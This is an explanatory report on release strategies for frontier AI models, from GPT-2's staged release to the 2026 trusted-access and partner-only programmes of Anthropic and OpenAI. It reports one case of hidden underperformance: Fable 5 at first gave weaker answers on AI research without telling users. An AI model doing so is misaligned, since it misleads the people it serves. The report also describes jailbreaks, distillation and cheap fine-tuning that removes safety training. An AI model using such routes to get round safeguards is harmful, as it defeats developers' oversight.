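# Uneven access controls on frontier AI models: open, restricted and partner-only release

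## Forms of release and what each lets a developer control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and each must decide who may use its model and on what terms. Some publish the model for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access with safeguards, and since April 2026 some have reserved their strongest models for vetted users or selected organisations. The choice matters most where a capability is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and attack. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them.

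A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. People often call such models "open source", but this usually overstates their openness, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains.

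### From staged release to structured access

The modern argument about release began in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model and the company's decision not to publish it in full, for fear of malicious uses. OpenAI instead released a small version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

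*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages. The company worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and it wanted time to study each size of the model before releasing the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions examined GPT-2 under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One of them, Cornell University, studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but very little action, though Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe.

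Limiting model size proved a crude form of control. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a smaller GPT-2 was worse at nearly everything, including harmless uses. The paper classes the episode as selective disclosure, in which a developer shares some information and withholds the rest, and argues that for dual-use technology there is no right amount to share. Microsoft researchers, for example, once published a chatbot without the final code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot was unusable as published, but users could find replacement code online and gain full use of it.

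Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without possessing it. It requires controls on who may use the model and for what, and further controls that stop users from escaping these limits by modifying the model or building their own version. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. The company treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. Critics object that such a system concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release lets people use a model freely but gives them no say in how others use it.

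Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) set out a scale that people still use, with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. As release becomes more open, outsiders can study and audit more, and the developer can control less. A later paper, *Beyond Release* (2025), adds that access also depends on resources, usability and utility. For example, few people own hardware that can run a very large model, whatever its licence allows.

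### The modes in use today

Developers have since added finer tiers at the hosted end of the scale, based on who the customer is. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that while a developer hosts a model, it can monitor use, impose rate limits, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The table compares the main controls across six release modes, from the tightest to the loosest. Withdrawing access means cutting off a particular user, and recalling the model means taking it, or a faulty version of it, away from all users.

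| Release mode | Checking identity | Watching use | Blocking requests | Withdrawing access | Recalling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Partner-only release | The developer or a government picks each organisation | Yes | Yes, often with some safeguards lifted | Yes | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Trusted access | Users show who they are and what they need the model for | Yes | Yes, with some safeguards lifted | Yes | Yes, unless the weights leak |
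| General release | Usually no more than a login | Yes | Yes, with the full safeguards | Yes | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | At the point of download, at most | No | Only through defaults that users can remove | On paper, through the licence | No |
| Open weights, permissive licence | None | No | Only through defaults that users can remove | No | No |

In a partner-only release, the developer or a government chooses who gets the model. The American developer Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. If a wider release is planned, the period in which selected defenders have the model before others do is called a defender-first window. Under trusted access, users apply, and the developer checks their identity and purpose before it relaxes any safeguards.

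General release lets any customer use the model, so the developer relies mainly on safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and block them or divert them to another model. Some people use jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should stop. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every broadly effective jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

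Hosting a model does not fully prevent copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, so a rival with an ordinary customer account can copy part of a model's ability. Query quotas make this harder. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief could remove the safeguards from a top model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025.

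The last two modes both make the weights public but differ in their licences. Meta publishes its Llama models under a licence that restricts their use. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and tells users that they may modify and redistribute them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, asks for the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025), many AI firms grant only some of these freedoms, and with conditions.

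A restrictive licence is weak protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites as a failure of enforcement. Checking people before they download a model adds little protection, because anyone who passes the check can send the weights to someone who would not. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI tried to begin with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked within 12 days.

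### One model in two modes

A host can change a model's safeguards without changing the model, so it can offer the same model in two modes at once. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a classifier detects such a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 and the user is notified; on average this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to the company's existing security partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned the reverse for a group of biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. It also keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. At one point the company suspended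 access to both models and later restored it, which only a developer that still holds the weights can do.

OpenAI divides access to GPT-5.5 into three levels, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a known flaw in a common web framework. An ordinary user who asks for working attack code is blocked or offered something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets the code and a test server to try it on. If the defender then asks to run the attack against a live target, GPT-5.5 refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group, will do it. For this top level, OpenAI went beyond switching off a classifier and trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive on security tasks. Individuals who use the most permissive models must also protect their accounts against phishing, because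 an identity check does little good if someone else can take over the account.

### Why published weights stay published

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary between release modes at the point where weights become public. Each download is a complete copy that runs without a connection to the developer. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they host, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but determined users can still find copies that others have saved or reposted. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the distribution platforms as the natural place for access controls after release.

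Safeguards can be lost in two ways when a developer releases a model's weights. Classifiers and usage monitoring run on the host's servers, so they aren't included in the release, and OpenAI warns businesses that adopt gpt-oss that they may have to build replacements. A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but users can change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In experiments collected by Toh and Jain, one team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. A third team did much the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, though in that case the developer can detect the attempt and revoke access. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the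 safety of altered copies.

Before release, developers can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts such filtering at ten times the effectiveness of later defences against harmful fine-tuning, though it may also weaken useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise ranks careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. OpenAI also tested its gpt-oss models before release by fine-tuning them for harm, and reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

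### One developer's decision and everyone's risk

No form of release lets a developer stop others from building and publishing similar models, as OpenAI found during the staged release of GPT-2. While OpenAI held back the full model, a student in Munich replicated it but decided not to publish, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By the time OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give others a complete test case of staged release.

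The Brown group supplied an adequate substitute, meaning another model or tool good enough for the task that the restriction was meant to prevent. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, defines the term for a particular capability and period, because a model may replace a restricted one for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. People can obtain a substitute by building one, stealing or distilling the restricted model, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a competitor to release something comparable. In Commey's model, each independent route *j* has a constant rate λ*ⱼ*, and the rates add up, so the average wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). Someone who can pursue two routes that would each take two years on average therefore waits an average of one year.

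A developer can slow some of these routes by guarding its weights and watching for distillation. But it cannot control what its competitors publish, and the risk depends on every model that people can get. Anthropic could limit Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners, but it had no say in the release of DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from China. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company may judge a model too dangerous for open release while another openly releases a comparable one after minimal evaluation. Assessing only how much risk each new model adds to what is already available is not enough either, because small increases can add up to a large one.

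## How developers have released their most capable models since April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that ordinary customers could not use. Anthropic chose which organisations could use its model, while OpenAI invited people who defend computer systems to apply and then verified their identities. The two companies have since adopted much the same approach. They release new models to the public with safeguards on, and lift some of those safeguards for users who pass a check.

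### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April together with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to defenders first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All eleven outside partners are headquartered in the United States, and at least one, Google, competes with Anthropic in developing frontier models.

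Anthropic said it wanted to give the people responsible for widely used software a head start with Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about). It set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). It also committed up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at that price, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

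Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill in security to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The partner-only release therefore kept programmers, chemists and others outside Glasswing from using the model for ordinary work, as well as from using its dangerous security skills.

Anthropic added partners from time to time. By June about 150 organisations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Techzine reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join.

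### The split into Fable and Mythos

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to offer everyone the same level of ability once its safeguards were strong enough. On June 9 it judged that they were, and released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for any customer and as Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic had good reason to keep cyber safeguards on the public version. In recent testing, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit (working attack code) for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

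Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 early with broad safeguards instead of waiting until it could make them narrower. The broad safeguards affected biology most. Earlier classifiers had blocked a small set of questions about biological weapons, but most biology and chemistry questions put to Fable 5 went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's reasons were that well-funded groups might seek the model's help with dangerous research and that models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

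Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give weaker answers to some questions about AI research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the rule so that Fable 5 would refuse requests about building highly capable AI, or pass them to a less capable model, and notify the user either way.

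*Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a US government order of June 12 then forced Anthropic to suspend both models for all users, and that the company restored them after the government lifted the order.

Anthropic has kept the split in both later versions. Its September announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), put Fable 5.1 on general release and offered Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access. The company estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work, and said it had responded to complaints about data retention and safeguards. The November 9 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lowered the price to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. Fable and Mythos cost the same, so approved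 users pay nothing extra to have safeguards lifted.

### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches. He said it did so because it had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

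The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and Amodei gave no date. In the same essay, he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The training delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As Amodei worded it, the release pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected partners in the meantime, as it did with Mythos Preview.

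### OpenAI's checks on users

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. To join, users submit a photo of a government-issued identity document, which the company Persona processes, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Those who pass get fewer refusals when they do security work. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive. OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

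OpenAI said that it wanted defensive tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". To do this, it planned to rely on automated verification instead of manual decisions about access, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The company also expected its models to keep improving at hacking. Their success rate in capture-the-flag exercises, which are contests on practice systems, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI therefore planned each new release as though the model could reach the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

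OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and, on May 7, released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so customers outside the preview lacked some permissions but little capability. In April, by contrast, customers outside Glasswing had no access to that program's model. OpenAI also offered selected maintainers of open-source projects credits and conditional access to Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws in code and proposes fixes.

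GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and planned to admit paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days. By comparison, Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Fable 5 came out.

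OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that other users could have the model review code for security flaws but not create exploits. OpenAI promised Daybreak members more complex uses later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can make Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for harmful actions by the model itself.

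OpenAI's rules allow general release of even a model rated Critical if the company considers its protections strong enough. In November, Anthropic applied a similar test to its new models and decided that its classifiers were not strong enough.

The table lists the two companies' main releases in order of date.

| Developer | Model | Date in 2026 | Release mode | Who is admitted | Stated reason |
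|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Early April | Partner-only release | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations at first, about 150 organisations by June | To give defenders of critical software a head start |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 14 | Trusted access | Security teams and individuals who pass checks | To spread defensive tools widely while preventing misuse |
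| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Late April | General release, plus trusted access | Any customer; verified defenders meet fewer refusals | To match safeguards to the user and the task |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 7 | Trusted access, in limited preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure | To support authorised testing that GPT-5.5 refuses |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | General release | Any customer | Safeguards had become strong enough |
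| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Partner-only release | Glasswing partners, with selected biologists to follow | To help defenders and, later, biomedical research |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | General release, after early access for some organisations | Paying customers and API developers; a small trusted group for the strongest cyber abilities | Stronger protections against misuse and harmful actions by the model |
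| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | General release (Fable), trusted access (Mythos) | Any customer; approved users in cybersecurity and life sciences | Safeguards to suit each group of users |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | General release (Fable), trusted access (Mythos) | As for version 5.1 | Fable's safeguards allow access for all users |

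Open-weight releases, such as DeepSeek V4, have no admission rules of this kind. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models but keeps its stronger models on its own servers.

### Who gets through the checks

Anthropic's verification programme for its Opus and Sonnet models used to have a single level of access. In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, which also cover Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each tier allows and who can apply.

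| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
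| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

The lowest tier opened Mythos to people whom Glasswing was not designed to reach, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting flaws). They can apply from an ordinary paid account. Applicants need government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. In April, only organisations that Anthropic selected could use this class of model.

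Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A security firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a redacted report, contract document or client reference. A company's internal red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, must show that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These rules favour established firms, and independent testers cannot apply for this tier.

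Anthropic decides on applications for the first two tiers itself, but reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Even an organisation that runs a power grid or a bank must show that it has authority to test such systems, and which tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. OpenAI likewise requires stronger verification for GPT-5.5-Cyber than for its middle level of access, and says that conversations with federal and state security leaders informed its approach.

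### What changes after approval

OpenAI and Anthropic lift similar safeguards at similar access levels. OpenAI's middle level and Anthropic's Defense Access both allow users to analyse malware, sort reported flaws by urgency and build ways to detect attacks. Both companies require the next level up for simulated attacks on an organisation's systems.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, and mass destruction of data or devices. Its biology safeguards also still apply to users approved for cybersecurity work. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from using GPT-5.5 to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

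Like OpenAI, Anthropic requires approved users to secure their accounts. Each organisation must use multi-factor login and replace its API keys, the codes that give programs access, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, even organisations in the lowest tier must use login methods that resist phishing. Those in higher tiers must also run background checks and control the devices that staff use. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users in Anthropic's developer console, the safeguards that were lifted apply again in all of its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

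Resale can also give a model to customers who have not passed the checks themselves. Anthropic's standard approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to serve clients needs a second approval, and its staff must operate the model themselves and review the results before handing them over. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products built on its models, as long as customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

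Both companies monitor approved users. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. For its strongest models, the company says it logs each time a person views retained data, does not train new models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It is also developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they control. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join the programme because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. OpenAI monitors trusted users for misuse and expects to admit more people as its monitoring and identity checks improve.

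Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but its rules provide no appeal. They can keep using the generally available models and any lower tier they qualify for. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. When an ordinary user's request triggers OpenAI's cyber safeguards, OpenAI displays a notice suggesting that the user rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. These options help a professional with a legitimate purpose more than a student who has none of the expected credentials.

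### Tighter rules for biology

In June, Anthropic planned to give biology access to only a small number of researchers. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

OpenAI asks applicants for biology access to verify their identity, their organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate scheme, open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers these institutions' biosafety and security controls before it grants access. It acknowledges its standard safeguards can create high friction for researchers with beneficial aims, but says it puts safety first in dual-use cases.

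An independent security researcher can therefore pass either company's checks with an identity document and a description of their work, while an independent biologist has no comparable route. Institutions can vouch for their researchers and supervise their laboratories, but requiring an institutional affiliation excludes capable people who don't have one, whatever their purpose.

### Other possible motives

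Both companies give safety as their main reason for restricting access, but other interests may also favor restriction. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only the first two weeks and, citing scarce computing power, planned to charge subscribers for use after that until it had enough capacity. A shortage cannot explain the split between Fable and Mythos, because both run on the same underlying model at the same price. A shortage is harder to rule out as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview, which cost two and a half times as much to use as its successor. If that price reflected the cost of running the model, limiting access to a few partners also saved capacity.

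Price also limits access, though it restricts users by what they can afford and not by whether their purposes are good. At launch, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* attributes the price to Anthropic's high infrastructure costs and notes that the company was far from profitable. Anthropic argued that the better model could do a task at a lower total cost.

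Rivalry may also explain OpenAI's April announcement. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) raises the possibility that it was "merely about Anthropic envy", but presents it as a safer way to release models that could do damage in the wrong hands. The dates give some support to both readings. OpenAI started the programme in February, before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had Mythos Preview, but announced the expansion only a week after Anthropic's launch.

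Some safeguards also protect a developer's commercial lead. Anthropic uses a classifier to block distillation, and says it does so because developers in authoritarian countries could copy Fable 5's abilities and release them without safeguards. The classifier also makes it harder for any competitor to copy a product that is expensive to develop. Either motive would lead Anthropic to build the classifier, so its existence is not evidence for one over the other.

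In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, but that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. By this account, delaying a launch costs Anthropic sales but may help it compete for recruits, and may put pressure on its competitors to be equally careful.

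## The case for restricted release as a head start for defenders

The main safety argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders a head start. A new model can find flaws in software faster than anyone can repair them, so if defenders and attackers receive it on the same day, attackers will probably be ready first. Supporters therefore want the people who maintain widely used software to have the model for a while before everyone else. They accept that attackers will eventually get something as good. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a policy analysis that broadly favours the approach, says that restriction "only buys time".

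### Why attackers would be ready first

Anthropic's main worry about Claude Mythos Preview was that it could exploit flaws as well as find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this one of the company's primary reasons for choosing Project Glasswing over a general release. In an earlier test on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, without some of its usual protections, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

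According to Just Security, attackers in the past exploited only about 5–6% of discovered flaws, and building an exploit took experts a lot of time. Defenders could leave many flaws unrepaired without harm. If exploits come to require much less time and expertise, that may no longer be safe.

Defenders also have more steps to complete than attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who discovers a flaw, builds an exploit and strikes, and a defender who has to discover the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. The defender also has to close every flaw, although one usable flaw may be enough for an attacker. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing patches, but it speeds up installation much less.

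When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. This was partly because people checked the most severe reports before sending them, to avoid flooding maintainers. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity.

### Who goes first, and for how long

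When the maintainer of a popular program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on the partner's code could affect more than 100 million people. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), written before Mythos, recommends that AI developers who must limit access favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms.

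Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* offers another reason to give the largest vendors early access. Language models work best on code like that in their training data, which includes the major browsers and the Linux kernel, so the makers of such software need to patch first. But this leaves out medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software, where an attacker who knows the field well could supply the expertise the model lacks. The essay therefore recommends giving specialists in these fields access too, since fifty companies cannot replace a whole research community.

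Supporters of restricted release think the head start can be temporary because they expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way to protect open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, as developers use them to fix code before releasing it. But they think attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if AI companies release these models carelessly. On this view, restriction is needed only during the transition. Flaws repaired during the head start also stay repaired after it ends.

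Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that defending the world's computer systems might take years. In June the company expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A head start of months would not cover years of work, so the case rests on repairing the most important software first. The case holds if partners are better prepared than they would have been after a simultaneous release, even if they haven't finished.

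Delay also gives the developer time to improve its own safeguards, whether or not partners repair anything. In April, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for a model like Mythos Preview.

### How many defenders to admit

OpenAI shares Anthropic's aim but objected early on to limiting access to a short list of partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published when the company started its own programme in February, predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available, some with open weights. The company wanted defenders to have its best models before then. In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rejected both unrestricted release and confining such abilities to a few selected organisations. It called the course between them "controlled acceleration".

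OpenAI argues that criminals can already do real harm with mid-level models, so defenders who are waiting for access are exposed to attacks now. The British government's cybersecurity agency takes a similar position, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) summarises as a need for defenders to adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do. OpenAI also appeals to fairness, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) questions whether it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". For small hospitals, school districts and water utilities that could not run such a model themselves, the company proposes to work through security firms and other intermediaries.

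*Asymmetry by Design* warns that shutting out too many defenders could create an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become more vulnerable as attackers adopt capabilities that defenders cannot use. It proposes promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to medium-risk ones, and limiting the most dangerous ones to a few defenders. Organisations without access could still benefit indirectly. For example, a government could keep a powerful model to itself but use it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems and show them their weaknesses.

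Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's position. In June it added organisations in over 15 countries to Glasswing, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A larger programme protects more systems, but each new user adds an account that an attacker could take over.

### The comparison with coordinated disclosure

Security researchers already give defenders time through coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure. A person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then waits before telling the public so that the maker can write a patch. The usual limit is 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension, and the maker has a reason to hurry because the flaw may be published after that. Anthropic follows a similar rule for the flaws that Mythos Preview finds, with a limit of 90 days plus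 45. For some unpatched flaws, it has published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of its report. The hash doesn't reveal the contents now, but it will later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had the report.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure from software flaws to AI. Anyone who discovered a dangerous ability in a model would report it to a coordinator, who would alert government agencies, AI developers and other defenders before the public heard of it. Glasswing went further and gave defenders the model itself. Schneier on Security describes the limited release as, in many respects, the kind of responsible disclosure researchers have long wanted.

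Private warnings alone may no longer be enough, because AI weakens the conditions that make them work. Landolt and colleagues identify three:

- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The maker can patch it before someone else finds it.
- Attackers need so long to turn a published patch into an exploit that most users have installed it by then.

The last condition matters because a patch shows which code changed, which reveals where the flaw was. Working back from a patch to an exploit used to take days or weeks and can now take hours. An attacker with a capable model can also find the same flaw independently, so keeping it secret offers less protection than it used to.

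Landolt and colleagues propose replacing the defender's lead in information with a lead in capability. For a time, defenders would have the newest AI model and attackers would have only the previous generation. In their mathematical model, this works better than releasing the AI model to both sides at once, which leaves attackers with the shorter path, or withholding it from everyone, which gives defenders nothing new.

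Unlike the disclosure of a software flaw, restricted release has no clear end point. A patch fixes one flaw, and once users have installed it, publishing the details does little harm. But a model keeps finding new flaws, including in code written after the head start began, so the developer can't wait until every flaw is fixed. It has to judge when critical software is safe enough, or when its own safeguards are good enough for a general release. Anthropic used the second test for Fable 5.

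A partner-only release also has no deadline set by outsiders. A software maker that is slow to patch knows that whoever found the flaw will publish it anyway, while a developer that extends a partner-only release mainly risks losing sales. Anthropic promised a public report on Glasswing within 90 days but set no date for releasing the model.

Choosing recipients is also harder. A warning about a software flaw has an obvious recipient, the maker of the program, but nearly every organisation that uses computers has an interest in early access to a model like Mythos Preview. Recipients also gain a general tool for attack, which gives them much more power than a warning about one flaw would.

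### Why one developer's restraint can matter

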